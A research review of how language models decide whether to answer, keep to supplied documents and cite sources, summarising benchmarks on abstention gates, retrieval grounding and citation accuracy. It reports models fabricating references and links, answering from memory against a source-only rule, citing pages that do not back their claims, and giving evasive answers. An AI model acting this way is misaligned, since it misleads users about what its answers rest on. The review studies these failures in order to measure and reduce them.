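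The prompt made GPT-5 mini more cautious, but changing the stakes had little further effect. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 should raise the confidence needed to answer from 60% to 90%, but coverage was 59% at the lowest reward and 61% at the highest. In a version without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, and the share of answers that were wrong rose from 41.8% to 42.5%. Only an extreme payoff had much effect. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

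*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models that were told they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The size of the penalty hardly changed how often they abstained, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

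Larger models may respond better to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Moon notes that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. Even so, at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than a model that never answered. A deployer can check a newer model by running the same questions with two very different penalties for wrong answers and counting the abstentions. If the model abstains equally often under both, the penalty isn't affecting its decision to answer.

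### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is a gate, a check outside the model that blocks an answer when the model's confidence is too low. Wang and colleagues found that applying the right threshold to each model's stated confidence improved scores for all ten models in their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But at penalties of 10 or more, every model still averaged less than zero, the score for never answering. The models were far too confident. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

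Moon first corrected for the model's overconfidence. The model judged whether its own answer was right, and Moon used labelled questions, meaning ones with known answers, to convert that judgement into a realistic probability. With this correction, the share of questions answered did fall as the threshold rose, from 46% at a 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method needed enough suitable labelled questions to learn from. In a separate test on one model at the 75% threshold, it scored worse than never answering when it had 100 labelled questions, but better when it had 200.

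*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) describes Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method that uses only prompts to decide whether a model should answer. The model first lists the facts it needs to answer a question, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average reaches a set threshold, the model answers from the facts that passed; otherwise, it abstains. This takes three calls to the model instead of one.

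Şenol tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models answered every question and got 13.1% wrong. With the gate at 0.90, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions. Wrong answers fell for every model, but 69% of the abstentions withheld an answer that ordinary prompting got right.

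Whether the gate is worth using depends on *L*, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. Per 100 questions, the gate removed about 4 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so if abstaining carries no penalty, it helps only when *L* is above about 2. The same threshold worked better on a second set, 300 ordinary factual questions put to five models. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% and right answers only from 58.8% to about 55.6%, so the gate helps there once *L* is above about a quarter.

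The threshold also gave only coarse control. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced coverage on the misconception questions only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale. Şenol therefore treats the threshold as a setting to tune, not a probability. The exact figures should also be read with some caution, because eight of the 11 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when asked directly, which is strangely close for models so different in ability.

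### What makes a task risky

Whether an error can be reversed can matter as much to *L* as how severe it is. A wrong date in a draft letter does no harm if someone corrects it before the letter is posted, but a wrong filing deadline may permanently end a legal claim.

Checking lowers *L*, because an error caught in time does little damage. Suppose *L* is 20 without checking, and a reviewer catches four in five errors. Ignoring the reviewer's time, *L* falls to 4, and the threshold drops from 95% to 80%. This only works if the reviewer can spot the mistakes. People often miss errors in fluent answers with plausible but irrelevant citations, and a reviewer who has to approve 200 answers in a morning will miss more of them. The person who asked the question is often the worst placed to check the answer, because they didn't already know it.

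The completeness of the sources affects both the chance of being right and how often the system abstains. Source-only answering leaves few questions unanswered if the collection covers nearly everything users ask, but if it covers only half of their questions, the other half go unanswered. Whether that is tolerable depends on *c*. In that case, an organisation may gain more from adding documents than from changing the model.

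The harm from giving no answer depends on what the user does next. Some will ask a colleague, while others will search the web and find something worse than the model's guess. It also matters whose losses are counted. A retailer that counts only its own will set a lower *L* than its customers would, and legal duties may leave it no choice.

### Three tasks worked through

The table applies this to three tasks, using the profiles of models A and B. The costs are invented. An organisation would use its own costs, and profiles measured on its own questions and documents.

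| Task | *L* | *c* | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.1 | 0.2 | None | 76 | 52 | −20 |
| Customer support, staff on duty | 4 | 0.5 | 70% | 26.5 | 33 | −50 |
| Customer support, at night | 4 | 1 | 60% | 22 | 14 | −100 |
| Drug safety | 30 | 1 | 94% | −290 | −38 | −100 |

In brainstorming, a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds and a refusal wastes slightly more, so the model should always answer. None of the three rules helps. Source-only answering would exclude the ideas the user wants, which aren't in the documents yet. The risk rises if a "fact" from the session ends up in a brochure, and whoever writes the brochure should check it as a separate task.

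In customer support, the choice between a cautious model and one that answers more often is close enough to depend on staffing. The cautious model is better when an employee can take over. At night, when a refusal leaves the customer waiting until morning, the model that answers more often is better. A company could also run one model around the clock and change only the gate's cutoff. Source-only answering makes sense at any hour, because what a customer may return depends on the company's own policy, not on what the model knows about shops in general. A link to the policy lets the customer check the answer. Questions about opening hours and contract cancellations probably deserve different cutoffs.

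For a pharmacist asking whether two drugs interact, model A is far worse than no assistant. Model B is better than none, because its score, although negative, is higher than the −100 for never answering. The case for all three rules is strongest here. The pharmacist can check a cited passage in seconds, and an abstention sends them to a reference book they would have used without the assistant. B's two errors still account for 60 of the points it loses, so the organisation should look for ways to catch them.

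### Where the method is weak

The costs are guesses, and nobody can say whether a missed drug interaction is 30 or 300 times as bad as a right answer is good. Often the choice of model doesn't depend on the exact figure. With free abstention, model B beats both model A and having no system at any *L* between 1.9 and 30, so two managers who put the cost at 5 and at 25 would choose the same model, though their thresholds would differ, at 83% and 96%. In the drug-safety example the guess does matter, because at a cost of 300 instead of 30 model B would score −578, far below the −100 for never answering. It is sensible to calculate the scores at the lowest and highest costs that anyone involved would defend. If the choice changes, those involved should resolve their disagreement about the cost.

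The more serious problem is miscalibrated confidence, which doesn't match how often the answers are right. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time. With an *L* of 9, a gate set at 90% lets all of them through, and each loses one point on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which for a chatbot could mean one for each type of question.

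Correcting the confidence scores helps only while the questions stay similar to those used to fit the correction. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at the 75% threshold, the gate let through 29% of answers and scored worse than never answering. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the gate withheld too many answers. Launching a new product changes the questions a support team receives in much the same way, so the team should redraw the curve after a launch.

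A single *L* also treats all errors as equal. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs 100,000. That adds an average cost of 10 to every question, more than the right answers can earn. A test of 300 questions would miss the mistake about 97% of the time, making the system look excellent. Testing enough ordinary questions to find it reliably would be too expensive. The organisation has to identify disastrous errors in advance, such as a tenfold overdose or a missed allergy, and write tests for them. If it can't show that the system handles those questions safely, it can send them straight to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

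## Does restricting a model to supplied sources reduce unsupported answers?

Giving a model the right documents greatly reduces how much it makes up. There is less evidence that telling it to use only those documents helps further, because most experiments compare a model that has documents with one that has none. Models also still answer some questions from memory when the documents don't contain the answer.

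### What the rule protects against and how developers apply it

Restricting a model to supplied sources guards against outdated knowledge from training, such as a treatment that a newer guideline has dropped, and against invented details, such as a false paragraph number or percentage. It also lets readers check claims against the supplied documents, which is easier to audit than an answer drawn from the model's parameters, where they can't trace a claim to its source.

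The simplest way to restrict a model to supplied sources is to give it an instruction such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources", which comes from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025).

A developer can also restrict the search tool to approved documents and turn off web browsing. This limits what the system can look up but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

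A stricter method has the model first copy, word for word, the sentences that bear on the question. Software confirms that each one appears in the documents, and the model is then told to answer from those quotations alone. This makes invented quotations easy to catch, but the model can still pick quotations that suit an answer it learned in training, or add information the quotations don't contain.

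None of these methods removes the facts a model has memorized, because the model processes a passage with the same parameters it uses to recall those facts. Without those parameters, it couldn't treat a carcinoma as a cancer or "shall" as stronger than "may".

In one small audit, a model told to use only the supplied text made only cautious mistakes. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, had a model classify each research paper as positive, neutral or negative evidence for treating Alzheimer's disease with a particular drug, using only its abstract. Experts agreed with 41 of 50 randomly chosen classifications. In the other nine, the model chose "neutral" where the experts saw weak or indirect signs of a benefit. It never invented a benefit in this sample, but with only 50 cases, the true rate could still be up to about 6%. Li and colleagues report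 no run without the instruction, so the model may have been just as cautious without it.

### A controlled test on clinical guidelines

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models with and without the same document, so differences between models can't explain any change in the answers. The document was a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. The researchers wrote 50 questions that could be answered from it, each about a fact, the strength of a recommendation, or a decision about a patient.

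In one condition the models answered from memory. In the other, software searched the guideline and put the five best-matching passages into the prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each response with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if the response contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or made up specifics. A missing citation didn't count as one.

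| Model | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, with passages | Hallucination, from memory | Hallucination, with passages | Grounded citations, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% | 59% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% | 89% |

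Overall, hallucination fell from 42% to 4%, or from about 106 answers in 250 to 10. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points, mostly because of the three weaker models. The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, partly because those models started near the top of the scale. But without the passages, more than a quarter of each model's answers contained made-up details, and supplying the passages eliminated nearly all of these fabrications. An organisation with a strong model therefore still has reason to supply documents.

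Hallucination also fell on new questions, from 32% to 1% on 25 more questions from the same guideline and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions from a guideline about a disease of the jaw.

With passages, between 51% and 89% of answers had a citation that a reader could trace to the retrieved text, up from 0% without them. The 0% was inevitable, since a model can't cite passages it doesn't have. Only 4% of Qwen's answers with passages contained a hallucination, but about half had no traceable citation, so readers couldn't use citations to check many of the sound answers.

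This experiment tests retrieval rather than the source-only rule. Vollmer and colleagues used the same general instructions in both conditions. They told the model it was an expert with comprehensive knowledge and never forbade it to use its memory, yet hallucination still fell by nine-tenths with retrieval. They also told it to give recommendation grades where possible, which encourages a model without the guideline to guess them. The 42% is therefore the hallucination rate for recalling the detailed content of one document, and many other tasks would start from a lower rate. Because the guideline answers every question, the test can't show what the models do when their documents don't contain the answer.

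### The failed blinding

Three surgeons also rated the answers. The researchers deleted citations and other giveaways to hide which answers came from a model with the guideline, because a rater who expects retrieval to help may score those answers more generously. When asked to guess, the surgeons were still right 98.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The surgeons' ratings therefore can't independently confirm the improvement, even though they show nearly the same gain in accuracy, 0.61 points. Expectations seem to have affected the ratings. The researchers had also loaded the guideline into a Custom GPT, OpenAI's ready-made tool for attaching documents to its models, and the surgeons' average rating of its answers rose from 3.80 in an earlier round to 4.78 in this one.

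The automated judge received no information about the condition, but it isn't fully independent. Vollmer and colleagues validated it by showing that its scores closely tracked those of the same surgeons, and they acknowledge that it may share the surgeons' bias. They put the most weight on figures computed from the search logs. Those figures involve no judgement, but they don't measure whether an answer is right.

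Judge bias alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop. Automated judges tend to favour long answers, and the answers written with passages were much shorter, averaging 264 words against 484. Shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The exact rates are less reliable. In the earlier round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of the Custom GPT's answers and in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory, compared with the judge's 36% for the latter. Vollmer and colleagues treat the judge's figures as replacing the surgeons', but the difference shows that the measured rate depends heavily on who applies the definition and how.

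### When the answer has been removed

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps to its documents by removing the passages that contained the answers. The test used 1,200 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model, Qwen3.5-Plus, could search up to eight times before it answered or refused, and it should have refused every time because the evidence was missing.

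Zeng and colleagues compared two search tools. Agentic Hybrid combines keyword matching with embeddings and returns the closest passages it has, even if none is relevant. With LogicalRAG, the model writes precise queries using AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases. If no passage contains both a person's name and the word "educated", a search for the two together returns nothing. LogicalRAG performed better, which they attribute to these empty results making it clearer that the evidence is missing.

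| Response when the evidence is missing | Agentic Hybrid | LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.767 | 0.828 |
| Wrong answer (hallucination) | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Correct answer (gold leak) | 0.105 | 0.090 |

"Gold leak" is the share of questions that the model answers correctly after the supporting passages are removed. Most of these answers presumably come from memory, though some may be lucky guesses or draw on a fact that also appears in a remaining passage. On HotpotQA, one of the three question sets, LogicalRAG had a gold leak of 15.8% and a hallucination rate of 11.0%, so more than half of the answers it gave were correct.

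An answer from memory breaks the source-only rule even when it is right. The model gave unsupported answers, right or wrong, to 17% of the questions with LogicalRAG and 23% with the hybrid tool, about twice the hallucination rates.

With no documents, the model correctly answered 51% of questions from the same three sets. If it could also have answered about half of the 1,200 questions correctly without documents, it withheld roughly four in five of those answers. That rate may be good enough for a help desk, but not for a hospital that has promised its staff that every statement comes from an approved guideline.

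The extra refusals don't seem to have lowered accuracy much when the evidence was left in. Both tools were about 72% correct on a full-size Wikipedia collection, and LogicalRAG was two points behind on smaller collections. Because the comparison changes only the search tool, it can't show how much a source-only instruction contributes. It does suggest that a developer can reduce unsupported answers without changing the model or its instructions.

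### Answers from long documents

FACTS Grounding, one of the four tests in the suite that Cheng and colleagues run, measures how well models follow an instruction to answer only from a supplied document. Each task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the response, which fails if any claim lacks support.

Evasive responses also fail. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that quarter. The supplied document supports that reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

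The table sets some of the scores from December 2025 beside the same models' accuracy on a closed-book test from the suite.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62% | 31% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% |

A model's knowledge is a poor guide to how well it keeps to a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than half as many closed-book questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro but did just as well with documents, while o3 knew a good deal but did badly with documents. By March 2026 the best score had risen slightly to 76%, for GPT-5.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

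The judges make many mistakes, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers contain unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 320 responses. Their published rates imply that people accepted 252 of the responses and rejected 68. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 good responses and wrongly accepted 22 of the 68 bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 42 and wrongly accepted 35. If the judges made errors at those rates throughout the test, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%.

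The top models may therefore be close to the highest score the test can give. Models also tend to rate their own output higher, and both judges come from companies whose models lead the table. Using two judges reduces this bias, but the remaining bias may still put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

Scores on other tests of this kind aren't comparable. Vectara's summarising test sets an easier task and uses a different judge, a detector that scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Both tests give every model the document, and neither includes a run where the model is free to use its memory, so they rank models without measuring how much the restriction reduces unsupported answers.

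### Commercial legal research tools

Legal research tools were an early commercial use of retrieval, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations. But in 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was still less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate tool, answering 65% of queries accurately, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

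LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study behind these figures outdated and criticises people who still use it against vendors in 2026. The study didn't cover the companies' newer products, Protégé from Lexis (January 2025) and CoCounsel from Westlaw (August 2025).

Independent evidence about the newer products is scarce. The testing company Vals AI ran a comparison in 2025, but Westlaw declined to take part and Lexis withdrew, according to Vaquill, which sells a competing tool. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One case doesn't establish an error rate, and the lawyer could have introduced the errors instead of the software. A law firm choosing between these tools has little evidence beyond its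 own trial, ideally one using questions whose answers its lawyers already know.

### What the search doesn't find

A passage that the search misses can't support an answer. In the clinical benchmark, the five passages given to the model included 92% of the guideline sections that the researchers had marked as necessary. If the search finds what is needed for 92% of questions, and the model gives a supported answer to 95% of those, then 87% of all questions get a supported answer. If a question depends on three separate passages, and the search has an independent 92% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 78% of the time.

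On the remaining questions, a model that follows the rule has to decline, even if the answer is in the collection. If the model breaks the rule and answers from memory, the user may not notice that it did.

To estimate how much a better search could help, Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly. Its accuracy rose to 4.96 out of 5, from 4.44 with the ordinary search and 4.08 from memory, and none of its answers contained a hallucination. The gain over the ordinary search came partly from supplying passages the search had missed and partly from no longer making the model pick the relevant passage out from four others. Still, improving the search might have helped DeepSeek more than switching to another model, since no model in the test scored above 4.48 with the ordinary search.

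A system may answer fewer questions correctly when it searches a larger collection. Zeng and colleagues also tested MA-RAG, a more elaborate system that divides the work among several agents. It answered 72% of questions correctly when it searched collections of about 6,000 to 11,000 passages, but only 45% when it searched a full-size Wikipedia collection. That is below the 51% that Qwen3.5-Plus answered correctly with no documents. Such a drop could come from refusals or from irrelevant passages that mislead the model, and these problems need different fixes. A developer who logs the passages retrieved for each answer can check whether the right one was there before attributing the error to the model.

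## Does requiring citations reduce unsupported claims?

Requiring citations makes a model's claims easier to check, but there is little evidence that it reduces the number of unsupported claims. Models often invent references when they have no documents to cite. If they are given documents, they usually cite real ones, but many of the cited documents don't support the claims they accompany.

### Three tests of a citation

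Checking a citation involves testing whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it to reach the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim and faithful if the model drew on the source. Suppose someone asks a medical AI assistant whether two drugs interact. If the model answers from its training and then cites a document that happens to confirm the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

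A reader can still use such a citation to verify the claim. But if the hospital updates the document, a model that was answering from memory may keep giving the old answer and citing the document, which now contradicts it.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines citation recall as the share of claims supported by their cited sources, excluding sentences that need no citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

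Here is an invented answer about annual leave, drawn from a staff handbook:

| Claim | Page cited | Does the handbook support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get 28 days' leave a year | 4 | Yes, on page 4 |
| The leave year starts on 1 April | 4 | Yes, on page 4 |
| Staff can carry over five unused days | 6 | Yes, on page 6 |
| They must use those days by the end of June | 6 | No |
| Part-time staff get leave in proportion to their hours | None | Yes, on page 5 |

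The cited pages support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. But only one of the five claims, the June deadline, has no support in the handbook.

Adding "page 5" to the last claim raises both recall and precision to 80% without changing the answer's information about staff leave. Deleting the June deadline instead raises recall to 75% and precision to 100%. Only the deletion removes an unsupported claim, so a rise in recall can mean that claims have become easier to check, that fewer of them are unsupported, or both.

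Precision is also easy to inflate. If the answer kept all five claims but cited a page only for the first, precision would be 100% and recall 20%.

### Citations from memory

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested what happens when models have to cite sources without being given any documents. They asked four models 144 questions from six academic fields and required a paragraph and a list of references for each. They used five versions of the prompt, including one that asked for a survey of the field, one that allowed only references from a certain range of years, and one that told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents.

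The models produced 17,443 citations. Software looked each one up in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two large indexes of academic work, and compared the title, authors, year and place of publication. The table gives the percentage that the software confirmed as real.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
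| Survey of the field | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Range of years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| No claim to training documents | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| All three conditions | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

No model reached 50% under any prompt. Requiring a range of years hurt performance more than any other single condition, probably because every range ended in 2025 and models reproduce recent papers least accurately. The references still had the requested fields, and fewer than 3% had a date outside the range, so software that checked only the format and dates would have accepted nearly all of them.

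The confirmed rates slightly understate how many citations were real. The software couldn't classify 36% to 61% of the citations, because part of the reference matched a real work and part didn't. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. Adjusting for this raises the best rate to about 52%, and the effect of the date range remains.

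Newer models also invent references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes, brain injuries and similar conditions. On 10 March 2026, they asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics. They turned off web search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They found that 55.0% contained an error, which could be as small as a wrong volume number, and 28.3% did not exist.

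| Model | References with any error | References that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The choice of model matters, but even the best of the three made up one reference in twelve. Upgrading to a newer model may not reduce fabrication. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, found that fabrication fell by about a third between two generations of OpenAI's models but rose by 8% between two generations of Anthropic's.

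In the same audit, the ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses when nobody asked for references. This suggests that asking for citations causes a kind of error that would otherwise rarely occur.

Hung, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, measured how a prompt's instructions change the answer. In August 2025 they asked GPT-5 ten questions about cavity preparation, the drilling and shaping of a tooth before a filling. They wrote four versions of each question, and half the versions included the sentence "Please cite peer-reviewed dental research."

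With that sentence, 19 of 20 answers contained citations, compared with 5 of 20 without it. (The unprompted citations don't necessarily contradict the larger audit, because Hung and colleagues counted any citation marker.) Answers also grew from about 3,100 characters to 5,100, which gave more opportunities for mistakes.

Five raters gave slightly higher marks for factuality to the answers that had to cite, 2.78 out of 3 against 2.64. But the raters agreed with each other no better than chance, so the difference is almost no evidence about accuracy. Nobody checked whether the references were real or supported the text, so the experiment shows only that a one-sentence instruction to cite can make an answer look better researched.

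A model without documents may invent references if the prompt demands a fixed number, so it needs to be allowed to give none. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B for exactly three DOIs, the permanent identifiers of academic articles, and between 25% and 35% of responses supplied three. When the prompt let the model give fewer or say that it was unsure, about 75% of responses contained no DOIs and expressed uncertainty. The test used only 20 prompts in each setting and counted DOIs without checking where they led.

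### Working links and unsupported claims

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism of how well eight AI search tools cite news articles. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

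The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 worst, with 94%. Across its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Access to a search tool evidently doesn't stop a model from making up links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that commercial systems may write web addresses from memory instead of copying them from pages they have opened.

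By 2026 broken links were much less of a problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search. Software opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it backed the specific facts in the claim. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages backed the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. GPT-5.4's links almost always worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its claims passed the factual check.

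The two audits used different tasks, so comparing their results can't show how much the technology improved between them. They found different kinds of error. A reader who clicks a dead link can tell that something is wrong, but a working link to a page on the right subject gives no such sign, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

In tests by Onweller and colleagues, models' sources supported fewer of their claims when the models could search more. With a limit of 2 tool calls, such as searches, GPT-5.4's sources backed 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they backed 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The shares of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. If so, asking for a more thorough report may make it less reliable.

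The factual scores are probably somewhat harsh. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. The software also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that cited a page only for the last sentence could fail on the three before it.

### Finding the right passage

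Answering from a small set of supplied documents is easier for a model, but it still has to cite the right part of them. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested FullCite, a method in which the model follows every claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation from that document.

The simplest version instructs the model to quote the documents it cites. In a second version, software checks each quotation against the cited document and replaces any slightly inaccurate wording with the closest passage. A third version restricts the model as it writes, so that once it starts a quotation it can only produce words that come next in the document.

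The table compares the first two versions for two small models on ASQA (general questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Scores run from 0 to 100. The first two columns combine precision and recall against the documents and passages marked as correct, and the last measures how close the quotation is in meaning to the claim.

| Model and questions | Right document | Right passage | Similarity to the claim |
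|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, ASQA | 34 → 81 | 13 → 62 | 57 → 52 |
| Qwen3 8B, BioASQ | 58 → 49 | 6 → 24 | 65 → 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ASQA | 18 → 53 | 12 → 42 | 64 → 73 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BioASQ | 37 → 43 | 29 → 21 | 69 → 72 |

Both models identified the right document more often than the right passage. A citation that names only a document can therefore look accurate even when the model couldn't identify the passage containing the evidence.

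Yeginbergen and colleagues describe a trade-off between locating evidence and matching it to the claim. Correcting Qwen's quotations clearly showed this trade-off, as the model located passages better but the passages were less similar to the claims. Gemma did not show it as clearly. All its scores rose on ASQA, while on BioASQ it got worse at finding passages and similarity increased. The trade-off may be specific to one model rather than a general effect of citation.

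Similarity between a claim and a quotation is also a poor measure of whether the quotation supports the claim. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" are very similar but contradict each other. The researchers add that because a model writes the claim and the quotation together, the two tend to resemble each other whether or not the source backs the claim.

Strictly enforcing citations reduces the number of questions the system answers. If the model failed to produce a valid citation after three retries, the system replied that it couldn't answer from the documents, which happened about 40% of the time on ASQA. The models also cited earlier documents more often. BioASQ supplies five documents per question, and 82% of citations went to the first two. A developer can test for this bias by shuffling the documents and seeing whether the citations change.

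### Easier to check or less often wrong

All versions of FullCite require citations, so comparing them can't show how the requirement affects unsupported claims. Hirsch and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, using AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. In AI-Q, several models search the web and take notes, and another model, the orchestrator, writes the report. AI-Q already cited its sources, but the researchers added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

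On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, while the reports' quality score didn't change. The results are encouraging for one sentence, but the standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so that gain could be chance.

Hirsch and colleagues separate hallucinations, which are claims that nothing in the model's input fully supports, from citation mistakes, such as a missing reference for a claim that has a source. The share of the orchestrator's errors that were hallucinations also changed, from about 30% before the change to about 40% afterwards.

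Combining these shares with the recall figures suggests that, per 100 claims, the orchestrator's citing mistakes fell from about 21 to 14, while its hallucinations stayed at about 9. These estimates are rough, partly because the first breakdown comes from 20 questions rather than 50. They suggest that the added sentence made more of the model's claims checkable but did not reduce the number it invented.

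A system with higher recall can still make up more claims. On the set of 20 questions, AI-Q had a recall of 59% and MS-Agent, a rival system, 29%. But hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's errors and 11% of MS-Agent's. That is roughly 13 hallucinated claims per 100 for AI-Q and 8 for MS-Agent, so MS-Agent probably made up less. Its reports did sometimes cite its own internal notes, which no reader could open. A third system, TrajectoryKit, had a recall of 7%, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics attached to sources that didn't contain them.

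Training a model on cited answers may reduce unsupported claims more than instructing it to cite sources. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), such training cut Mistral-7B's hallucination score from 0.078 to 0.010. But the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B reached zero hallucination in English without writing any citations, because it gave vague answers that avoided specific facts. The training can evidently reduce hallucination by making a model vaguer, and users may find those answers useless.

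### Whether the source shaped the answer

Van Dort and Heuss studied what leads Llama 3.1 8B to cite a source. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to write the opening bracket of a citation.

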